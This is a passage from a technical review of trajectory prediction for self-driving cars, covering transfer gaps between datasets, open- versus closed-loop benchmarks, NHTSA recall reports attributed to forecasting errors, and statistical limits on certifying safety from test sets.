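Suppose that speeds average 10 m/s in two datasets, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s in the narrow one and 6 m/s in the broad one. The divergence of the narrow dataset from the broad one is 0.65, because the broad one covers nearly all of its speeds. The divergence in the other direction is 2.90, because the narrow dataset has almost no examples of the fast and slow traffic in the broad one. A model trained on the broad dataset should therefore perform better on the narrow one than a model trained on the narrow dataset performs on the broad one. The divergence of nuScenes from Waymo's data is 358, and the divergence of Waymo's data from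 nuScenes is 36,602, which fits the direction of transfer that UniTraj found.

To check the divergence measure, Westny and colleagues trained a smaller version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, for 552 pairs. They converted all the data to ten positions a second and scored the models by the average error of the best of six predicted paths over 3 seconds. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. Comparing only average speeds gave a correlation of 0.62.

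The correlation of 0.81 uses the raw error on the new dataset, so it isn't direct evidence about transfer gaps. Almost any model makes small errors on slow pedestrians, and a measure that only tracked how easy a dataset is would also correlate with error. A further test avoids this problem by comparing different training sets on the same target. For each of the 24 targets, the team picked the training set with the lowest divergence and checked how it ranked among the alternatives. They repeated this with simpler selection rules.

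| Rule for choosing the training set | Average rank | Among the best three | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest divergence | 3.0 | 83% | 0.10 m |
| Closest average speed | 6.3 | 38% | 0.34 m |
| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 21% | 0.98 m |
| Random choice | 11.9 | 13% | 2.59 m |

The excess error is the difference from the error with the best available training set. Divergence is a good guide here, but the setting is favourable because the summarising network had trained on the target datasets, and Westny and colleagues chose some settings of the divergence by how well they predicted these same results. When they left Waymo and two other datasets out of the network's training, it still placed each one near a plausible match, such as Waymo near Argoverse. They didn't repeat the 552-pair comparison with that network.

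Choosing among 24 datasets this varied is also easier than many practical choices, because avoiding pedestrian data when the target is a motorway removes several bad options. A company choosing between data from two similar cities would need finer distinctions, and the study doesn't test whether the measure can make them.

INTERACTION and several other drone datasets diverge little from datasets recorded by cars, and some of these pairs are among the most similar, which suggests that the camera's viewpoint matters less than the traffic. Highway data diverges more. Models trained on city traffic had more trouble on highways than highway models had in cities, even though highway traffic is easy to predict for a model trained on it.

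Divergence also helped to predict how much fine-tuning a model on a new dataset raised its error on the old one. Across 20 pairs formed from five datasets, the team found a rank correlation of 0.73 between divergence and the rise in error. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.40 to 0.91.

### More data or local data

If models fail in new places because their training data lacks certain speeds, road shapes or situations, training them on enough data from many places should close most of the gap. The result in DeepUrban that best supports this view comes from tests on nuScenes. ScePT's final error for vehicles was 3.00 m when it trained on 500 nuScenes scenarios, and fell by 44 per cent to 1.67 m when Selzer and Flohr added 505 scenarios recorded by a drone at a single junction in Munich.

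Such a large gain suggests that the original model had too little data, or too little of the right kind. A model trained only on the Munich scenarios had an error of 3.05 m on nuScenes, just 5 cm more than the model trained on nuScenes itself. That is a small transfer gap, but both models are weak. Selzer and Flohr observed that predictions became more passive after the Munich data was added, probably because the crowded junction contains so much slow and stopped traffic. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from variety without a comparison that adds the same number of nuScenes scenarios instead.

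Adding more locations did not improve the vehicle forecasts further. The error was 1.73 m when Selzer and Flohr also added the other German sites, and 1.72 m with San Francisco. More data from a single place also soon stopped helping much. Within Munich, the vehicle error fell from 0.87 m with a quarter of the training scenarios to 0.72 m with half of them, but only to 0.68 m with all of them. The pedestrian error hardly changed when more than half of the scenarios were used.

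Size is also a poor guide to which data to add. Waymo's dataset is the largest of the 24 in Westny and colleagues' study, so choosing the largest dataset means training on Waymo for every target except Waymo itself. Models trained on Waymo did well on many targets, but choosing by size gave an average excess error almost ten times that of choosing by similarity. Waymo was also among the hardest targets, and only models trained on Argoverse or the Lyft dataset came reasonably close to competitive errors on it. Each model was trained on a single dataset and had 1.35 million parameters, less than a fifth of QCNet's usual size. A larger model trained on all the datasets together might do much better.

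Even so, some differences between places can't be learned from data recorded elsewhere. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers in one town enter a roundabout when they have a 3-second gap, but only 40 per cent do in another. A model trained equally on both towns, with no input that distinguishes them, will learn a probability of 60 per cent. Ten times as much data would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both towns. A model that can identify the town from its map could learn both figures, but it would still have no data on drivers in a third town.

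The Sunnyvale and San Francisco results, in which local data reduced the error where additional data from elsewhere had not, would be consistent with this explanation, but also with the models having learned the test streets. An experiment could distinguish the two by keeping the total number of training scenarios constant, replacing some with scenarios from the new city, and testing only in districts of that city absent from training. If the error still fell, the model would have learned something about the city's traffic that applies beyond the streets in the training data.

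## 2020 to 2026: whether lower prediction error means better driving

QCNet's error in Stuttgart was much higher without local training data, but that doesn't show whether a car relying on its forecasts would drive worse. Some errors never change what the car does, and when one does, the drivers around it react in ways that a recording can't include.

### What a recording leaves out

Suppose a recording shows a self-driving car waiting to merge while a van drives past in the next lane at 10 m/s. If researchers replay the scene with new software that merges in front of the van, the van keeps its recorded speed and hits the car, although a real driver would probably have braked. Motional's page for its planning-software contest, *2023 nuplan challenge*, shows such false collisions.

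An open-loop test also starts every forecast from the human driver's position, so errors don't accumulate from one forecast to the next. Suppose a model's forecast of the car's own path drifts 10 cm to the right every second. In the test, each one-second forecast is only 10 cm off. If the car follows the forecasts and nothing corrects the drift, it will be 80 cm off after 8 seconds, in a position that few drivers in the training data took. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) criticizes standard benchmarks for missing this accumulated error, and tests a model by executing its forecasts and making new ones as the car moves.

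Prediction errors of the same size can also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose an oncoming car ends up 2 m from the nearest predicted endpoint, so the minFDE is 2 m. If the car has simply travelled 2 m further along its own lane than predicted, the self-driving car's path is still clear. But the minFDE would be the same if the oncoming car had cut a corner and ended up 2 m to the side, in the self-driving car's lane, where the two could collide head-on. An error along the lane can be just as dangerous if the road user is directly ahead and braking.

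### Predictors inside a simulated car

The closed-loop track of the 2020 INTERPRET challenge was meant to run each submitted predictor in a simulated car, with a planner acting on the forecasts and the surrounding vehicles reacting. This could have linked prediction errors to collisions and near-misses, but its results don't seem to have been published.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They tested eight predictors, from the constant-velocity method to LaneGCN and HiVT, in SUMMIT, a simulator with real road maps and dense traffic. They trained the learned models on recordings from the same simulator, so a mismatch between real and simulated traffic can't explain the results.

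The study paired each predictor with two planners. RVO treats the forecasts as certain and picks a speed that avoids the predicted paths. DESPOT searches many possible futures and allows for other road users' reactions. Both controlled only the car's speed along a fixed 50 m route. The driving score averaged three normalised measures: how often the car came within 1 m of another road user, how fast it drove, and how smoothly it drove.

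Tran and colleagues compared this score with each predictor's error on the recordings and with its error during the simulated drives. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. The paper lists only changes in correlation, so the values below are calculated from those changes, assuming that its "total" disparity is the distance from −1.

| Error measure | With RVO | With DESPOT |
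|---|---|---|
| Average error on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Average error on recordings, best of six paths | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average error during the simulated drives | −0.77 | −0.51 |

The usual average error on recorded traffic did not indicate how well the car would drive. With the DESPOT planner, the car even tended to drive better when it used predictors with larger errors. Tran and colleagues attribute most of this disparity to a "dynamics gap", which arises because each predictor makes the car drive differently and so changes the traffic that the predictor then has to forecast.

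The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. With eight predictors, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only one of the six does. With the RVO planner, the best-of-six error, which is closest to what leaderboards use, correlated with driving performance almost as strongly as the error measured in simulation. Causation may also run both ways, since smooth driving may make the surrounding traffic easier to predict.

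Computing time mattered a great deal with DESPOT, which needs many predictions for each decision. Tran and colleagues ran the simulator in real time, then slowed it down to give the planner more computing time. The table gives driving scores for six of the predictors (higher is better).

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
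| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the car drove best with the constant-velocity method. HiVT's deficit of 0.137 shrank to 0.008 when the simulator ran 30 times slower, so nearly all of it came from computing time, and faster hardware would also reduce it. But even with ample computing time, the neural networks gave the planner no clear advantage over constant acceleration. With 50 drives per predictor in each setting, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

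### Error measures that consider the planner

Some researchers have tried changing the measure while keeping the recordings. Tran and colleagues describe two early attempts. PKL, designed for object detection, compares the plan a car would make from the software's output with the plan it would make from the ground truth. CAPO gives more weight to errors about road users that the car is likely to react to. Such measures can distinguish between the two 2 m errors in the example above, because only one changes the car's plan, but they can't show how other drivers would respond to that plan.

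Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, again found only a weak relation between average error and driving performance, this time in 9,059 real-world scenarios. They argue that accuracy matters most on a quiet highway, whereas at a busy crossing the planner needs forecasts that cover everything a neighbour might do. Their measure therefore combines average error with the spread of the predicted paths. A neural network estimates how critical each scene is, and spread counts for more in critical scenes. At each future moment, the spread is

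D = √det(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predicted positions. If the positions have a standard deviation of 3 m along the road and 1 m across it, with no correlation between the two, D is 3. If both are 1 m, D is 1.

Da and colleagues report that, for several predictors and planners, the combined measure tracks driving performance better than error alone. But D doesn't depend on the true path, so a model could raise it by scattering predicted paths across places where nobody would drive. The error term should discourage this, but it has the least weight in the most critical scenes.

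### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

The best-known evidence against open-loop scores concerns planners rather than models that predict the motion of other road users. nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how well a planner forecasts the human driver's path over the next 8 seconds. In its closed-loop tests, the planner drives for 15 seconds and is scored on progress, comfort and safe distances. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

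*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on all of these scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
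| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score in reacting traffic is −0.77 when the hybrid is excluded. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) follows the centre of a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. If it chooses a different lane from the human driver, its open-loop score drops even though it drives safely. PDM-Open, a small network, predicts the human's lane well but gradually veers off the road when it follows its own forecasts.

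PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly that a better open-loop score need not mean better driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of a plan, so Dauner and colleagues kept that part of PDM-Closed's path and let a network correct the rest. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not change the driving. They suggest limiting open-loop tests of planners to about 2 seconds, since only that part of the plan affects the car.

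PDM-Closed also predicts how other road users will move, simply by assuming that each keeps a constant velocity. The planner tries 15 combinations of speed and sideways position and checks each against these forecasts. Without any forecasts, its score in reacting traffic falls from 92 to 86. A better predictor can therefore add little on nuPlan's ordinary scenes.

### Rare situations in interPlan

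nuPlan may reward simple planners because most of its scenes are simple. PDM-Closed can't change lanes and still scores 92. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for harder cases among the existing test scenes and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Of these, 28 were faults of the simulation, such as a car starting off the road or a simulated driver running a red light, and 13 were basic planner failures in undemanding scenes.

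Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, interPlan, by adding obstacles, people and traffic to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and lane changes at three traffic densities. Some simulated drivers give way early, while others brake only once the self-driving car has fully entered their lane. They tested every planner without further training.

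PDM-Closed still ranked first among the existing planners, but it scored 42. IDM fell from 77 to 31, and GameFormer, a learned planner, fell from 75 to 11. Almost every planner scored zero at accident sites. PDM-Closed's 42 overstates how well it drove, because it scored 62 in each group of lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the lane it was supposed to enter.

These are raw drops, and the scoring is also stricter, since a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. Measuring a transfer gap would require comparison with a planner trained on such scenes, which isn't possible with interPlan because the altered scenes have no recorded human solution. IDM isn't trained, so its drop reflects the harder scenes and the limits of its rules. Across the eight planners, the rank correlation between ordinary and rare scenes is 0.82, so a closed-loop score in ordinary traffic was a fair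 guide to a planner's rank in rare scenes, though it didn't reliably predict its score there.

Hand-built scenes can contain mistakes. One scenario in *interPlan* (2024) turned out to be unsolvable, according to the benchmark's code repository. The team replaced it, and the results stayed the same because every planner also failed the new one.

### How realistic the simulated traffic is

Closed-loop scores depend on how the simulated drivers behave. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles, and the benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), notes that this may favour the planner based on the same model. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) retested 14 planners among simulated drivers trained on recorded driving. Nearly all scores fell, although many planners improved at turns and lane changes. In deliberately difficult scenes,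 the learned planners failed abruptly, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

Since 2023, Waymo has run *Sim Agents*, a public challenge for simulated drivers. A model receives 1 second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 possible futures for everyone in the scene. It must do this step by step, basing each movement on what all the road users have done so far. It must also control the self-driving car separately from the other traffic, so that new driving software could replace the part that controls the car. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) explains that simulated traffic is useful for testing only if it responds to whatever the car does.

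The realism score measures how probable the recorded future is according to the 32 simulated ones. If a recorded car is travelling at 8.4 m/s after 5 seconds, and its speed falls in the same narrow band in 16 of the 32 simulations, the estimated probability is about one half, compared with about 6 per cent if it does so in only two. The score combines such estimates for speed, acceleration, turning, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

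The 2023 winner, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.517 for realism. The entry with the lowest minADE that year was again less realistic than others. Waymo recalibrated the realism score in March 2024, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the 2024 version, SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scores 0.653 according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

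More recent results show that models with higher realism scores can also drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares models trained mainly by self-play, in which copies of one model learn by driving among each other, with SMART, which learned from 52 days of human driving. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer drives than the self-play models, which scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 with a little. Since 2025, Waymo's *Scenario Generation* has set a harder version of the task, in which models must also generate the other road users' starting positions.

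Some researchers prefer replayed traffic despite the false collisions. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replayed traffic for testing, because the test results would otherwise depend partly on the model that moves the other vehicles.

### A new city in closed loop

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured how well driving software trained in Boston drives in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They trained one network to imitate drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenarios from Boston and another on the same number from Singapore. Both networks then drove in a simulation of Singapore, with 9 seconds to reach a given destination.

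| Driving software | Drives that reached the destination in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% |
| Trained in Boston | 42% |
| Trained in Singapore | 55% |
| Trained in Boston, then practised on Singapore's map | 87–94% |

The transfer gap is 13 percentage points, so moving to a new place worsens closed-loop driving as well as prediction error. Unlike most comparisons between datasets, this one kept the amount and format of the training data the same. But the reference is weak, because the network trained in Singapore failed in almost half its drives. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data.

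The Boston network failed mostly by leaving the road, which it did in 36 per cent of all drives. It ran out of time in about 21 per cent and collided in 4 per cent. After copies of the network trained by driving among each other on Singapore's map, without any recordings of local drivers, the share of drives that left the road fell to 0.9 per cent (last row of the table). The same training on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore.

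These results provide little evidence about local driving habits. In the main tests, the same network controlled every moving vehicle, so software trained in Boston interacted only with vehicles running the same software. The network also drove the vehicles directly rather than supplying predictions to a separate planner. No study seems to have paired a forecasting model that has a known transfer gap with a fixed planner, then compared the driving with that of a locally trained predictor using the same planner. Tran and colleagues' experiment could be repeated this way with two predictors, each trained in a different city.

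### When open-loop scores track driving

Open-loop tests remain useful because they are fast and give the same result every time. A closed-loop test of one model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes hours and varies from run to run. Open-loop tests also use real traffic, so they avoid the simulated-driver errors that spoiled many of the hard cases Hallgarten and colleagues found.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares planners' open-loop scores with their published results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, to find which scores predict driving performance. For plain distance error, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners. Its table gives −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero.

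A score from the NAVSIM benchmark did much better. NAVSIM takes a planner's 4-second path, follows it through replayed traffic and computes

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress. A path that leaves that area scores zero even if it ends 1 m from where the human driver went. Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. Collision avoidance alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners avoided collisions in at least 97.8 per cent of cases.

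The sample is small, and newer planners tend to be better on every measure, which alone raises the correlation. SafeDrive was the main exception, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious driving, since the driving score penalises slow cars. But they also state that the benchmark version used for these figures reports slow driving separately, so the explanation is doubtful.

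Replay can hide differences in how cautiously planners drive. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, includes a closed-loop test of two planners whose driving scores differed by only 0.02. One got further by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Replay can't show this trade-off because the recording fixes the car's progress.

Improving an open-loop score can still improve the driving a little. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) trained software on open-loop quality alone to choose among a planner's candidate paths. In one simulator, the share of successful drives rose from 29.4 to 31.1 per cent, or about five more of the 280 scenarios. In another, the car made more progress and left the road less often but collided slightly more often.

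Distance error seems to be the most reliable guide to driving quality when the models being compared share a design. Waymo found that, within one model family, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as data and computing power grew. Wang, Jiang and colleagues add that this relation does not hold across different designs. A transfer gap compares two models of the same design, so distance error should be more reliable there. But Waymo's result comes from adding data and computing power, and a model trained in another city may make different mistakes from one trained on too little data.

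## 2023 to 2026: what failures on the road add to benchmark evidence

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its self-driving software files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even if a software update has already fixed every car. In three such reports from 2023 to 2025, companies attributed collisions to wrong forecasts of another vehicle's movement. In a fourth, a company attributed illegal driving to a change in its forecasting software. The reports are the companies' own accounts and contain few technical details, but they identify forecasting errors that affected real driving.

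### An articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from view. The bus then slowed. The software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

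The rear section was directly ahead of the car, so missing data can't fully explain the error. The system seems to have given more weight to an assumption about the section its sensors couldn't detect than to the movement of the rear section, which they could detect.

Cruise updated the software in all 300 affected vehicles two days later. A software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, had introduced the fault. In its *Equipment Recall Report*, Cruise called the collision anomalous and said the fault had caused no others. Cruise didn't explain how the update worked, so it isn't clear whether its engineers retrained a model or changed a rule.

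A location split would probably not have exposed this fault, because Cruise's account does not tie it to a particular street or city. A scenario-type split that withheld articulated buses might have shown that the software forecast them badly. Cruise could have tested for the fault more directly by running the old and new releases on the same recordings of articulated buses, including some in which the front section disappears from view before the bus brakes. Those recordings could have come from an ordinary test set, as long as Cruise scored them separately.

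Argoverse 2 is poorly suited to such a test. It gives each road user a single position and orientation, so it can't represent a bus that bends in the middle. Its focal agents must also be visible throughout the scenario, so a front section that disappears from view can't be one.

### A pickup towed backwards in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup straight along a shared turning lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's front wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup.

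The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect forecast of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. The company doesn't describe the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was facing, or that it would swing back in line behind the truck. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. Like Cruise's, its published account doesn't describe the technical change.

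The relevant split would withhold from training any vehicles whose direction of travel doesn't match their heading, which researchers could identify from the observed history alone. A dataset probably contains some reversing cars, but very few vehicles that travel backwards at traffic speed. Engineers could also alter a scene by turning a recorded vehicle around without changing its path. This would only roughly reproduce a towed pickup, but it would show whether the forecast depends too heavily on heading.

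A random split would be very unlikely to include a real example of a badly towed vehicle. By February 2024, Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is about 670,000 hours, nearly 900 times the length of the Argoverse 2 forecasting dataset. Waymo's cars may have met other badly towed vehicles without hitting them, but the company described the configuration as exceptionally rare.

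### Later recalls that name prediction

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the problem as an "inaccurately confident prediction". It could occur when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software predicted that the car would continue into the lane and planned a path accordingly. At more than 40 mph, the robotaxi might not have enough time to correct the plan. Zoox updated 270 vehicles.

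Best-of-six distance errors barely reflect this fault. If a model predicts five paths into the lane and one that stops short, the stopping path can give a minFDE near zero even at a probability of 5 per cent. The brier-minFDE would add (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, which is small for a mistake that can cause a crash.

A location split wouldn't necessarily help either, since cars edge out of driveways in every city. Speed was the condition that mattered. A scenario-type test could compare slow and fast approaches to creeping cars, but Argoverse 2 may have few fast approaches. *Beyond Features* found that vehicles in the dataset reach only about 70 km/h, and 40 mph (64 km/h) is close to that limit.

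The fourth case involved no collision. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a bus, and this feature made it drive on.

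A benchmark that scores only distance errors could miss such a fault, because a small change in a forecast can make the planner apply a different rule. A closed-loop test of the old and new releases in the same school-bus scenes would have been more likely to reveal it.

Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. However, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin from January 2026. NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into the recall on 6 November 2026. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The change in prediction may therefore be only part of the explanation.

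Four recalls are not enough to estimate how often bad forecasts cause failures on the road. Companies describe what their cars did but don't always identify the software component responsible. For example, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the robotaxi developer Avride describes unsafe moves into occupied lanes without mentioning prediction. Wrong forecasts of the neighbouring vehicle might have contributed to some or none of these moves.

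### What a perfect test result could certify

The Argoverse 2 test set contains 24,984 scenarios of 11 seconds each, or about 76 hours in total. Even if a model made no dangerous errors on this set, that would not show that such errors are rare enough for the model to be used on the road.

If the true probability of failure in a scenario is p, the chance of n scenarios in a row without a failure is

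(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For Argoverse 2, 3/24,984 is one failure in about 8,300 scenarios. Each scenario lasts 11 seconds, so this is one failure in about 25 hours, or one in 14 hours if only the 6 predicted seconds count.

The bound weakens quickly if there are any failures.

| Failures in 24,984 scenarios | 95% upper bound | Equivalent driving time |
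|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8,300 | 25 hours |
| 1 | 1 in 5,300 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 3,200 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 1,500 | 4.5 hours |

These figures apply only if "failure" means something much rarer than a miss. Even the leaderboard model DeMo++ has a miss rate of 12 per cent, and most of those misses would presumably not cause a collision.

The bound is also much weaker for rare road users. With no failures in the 463 scenarios with a scored cyclist or motorcyclist, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 150.

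Ruling out collisions as rare as those in Phoenix would take far more driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without one. At 15 mph that is 2 million hours, or about 26,000 test sets the size of Argoverse 2's. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) cites an earlier version of this argument, known as the "approval trap", which holds that proving through road tests that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers would take billions of kilometres.

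### Why the bound doesn't hold for Argoverse 2

The 3/n bound assumes that the test cases are independent and randomly sampled from the driving the car will do, but the test set meets neither condition.

The two collisions in Phoenix were separate events, but they weren't independent, because one badly towed pickup caused both. Similarly, if an unusual junction confuses a model, the model may fail all the test scenarios recorded there. The Argoverse 2 test set has about 11 scenarios per kilometre of road, and many of them are concentrated at intersections.

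A common approximation reduces the sample size to account for such clusters. If each junction contributes m test scenarios and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the effective number of independent cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five scenarios per junction and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the 24,984 scenarios would count as 8,328 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate would then rise to one in about 2,800 scenarios, or one in 8.5 hours. Both inputs are invented, and the real correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because such a test doesn't show whether failures cluster.

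Because of the random split, the result would in any case give no bound for a new city.

The second assumption fails because Argo AI searched its recordings for hard cases. Wilson and colleagues wanted to encourage methods that stay safe in rare events, rather than ones that do well on average over "easy miles". If failures are more common in the selected scenarios than in ordinary driving, the bound overstates the risk, but only for the kinds of difficulty that the selection favours. A pickup towed in a straight line at a steady speed would score low on sharp turns and strong braking, so the search could have made such cases rarer in the dataset than on the road.

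The selection of scenes can have a large effect on the upper bound for the failure rate. Suppose one kind of scene makes up 10 per cent of a car's driving but only 1 per cent of the test set, or about 250 scenarios. If the model fails in none of them, the upper bound for that kind of scene is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. Since the scene makes up 10 per cent of driving, it alone could account for one failure in about every 830 scenarios the car meets, ten times the rate that 3/n gives for the whole test set. To correct for the selection, researchers would need to know how likely each kind of scene was to enter the dataset, and they still couldn't say anything about kinds that it doesn't contain.

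### Evidence for a new city

Robotaxi companies can collect evidence in a city before they carry passengers there. Waymo has typically started in a new city by having people drive its cars to map the streets. It then lets the software drive with a specialist behind the wheel, removes the specialist for trips with employees, and opens the service to the public.

Recordings from the first stage are enough to estimate the transfer gap. Engineers can train a new model on some of the recordings and compare it with the existing model on the rest, ideally in districts left out of training. Later stages test the software in closed loop among real drivers.

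Local testing can reveal common problems quickly, but it can't rule out rare ones before a service opens. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 10 hours a day covers 1,000 hours a day, and would need 300 days without a serious failure to show that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours. A company that wants to open sooner has to rely partly on its record in other cities, which means assuming that its software transfers.

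A company can also open part of the area first. After the Las Vegas collision, Zoox stopped all its driverless cars. Two days later, after simulation and analysis had shown that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It tested its correction in simulation and in cars with a human driver before it reopened the faster routes. The safe area therefore depended on speed, a condition that applies in every city, rather than on how familiar the streets were.

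Regulators also set limits by type of road. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide.

### What rules and standards ask

Rules for self-driving cars generally start from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to declare these conditions and the system to recognise when it is about to leave them. Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authorities judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely in its intended locations and circumstances. The Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

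The United Nations' rules on automated driving systems rely on a safety case, along with tests and monitoring after launch. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its declared conditions. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case.

Two international standards deal more directly with unfamiliar situations. ISO 34502 sets out a process for testing a system in critical scenarios that its developers can reasonably foresee. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, a description that fits all four recalls. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also address coverage, or whether the tests include enough of the situations a car will encounter.

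The Cruise and Waymo collisions both happened where the companies had chosen to operate, so a declared operating area wouldn't have prevented them. Coverage is more relevant, but developers can only check for situations they have thought to define or that their data contains.

### Measuring which situations a dataset covers

To measure coverage, Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a graph, a network of points and links. Each point is a road user, with its type, lane, position and speed. Each link gives the distance between two road users and shows whether one is ahead of the other, behind it, in a neighbouring lane or in an oncoming one. The software leaves out redundant links. If three cars drive in a row, for example, it connects each car to the next but doesn't connect the first to the last.

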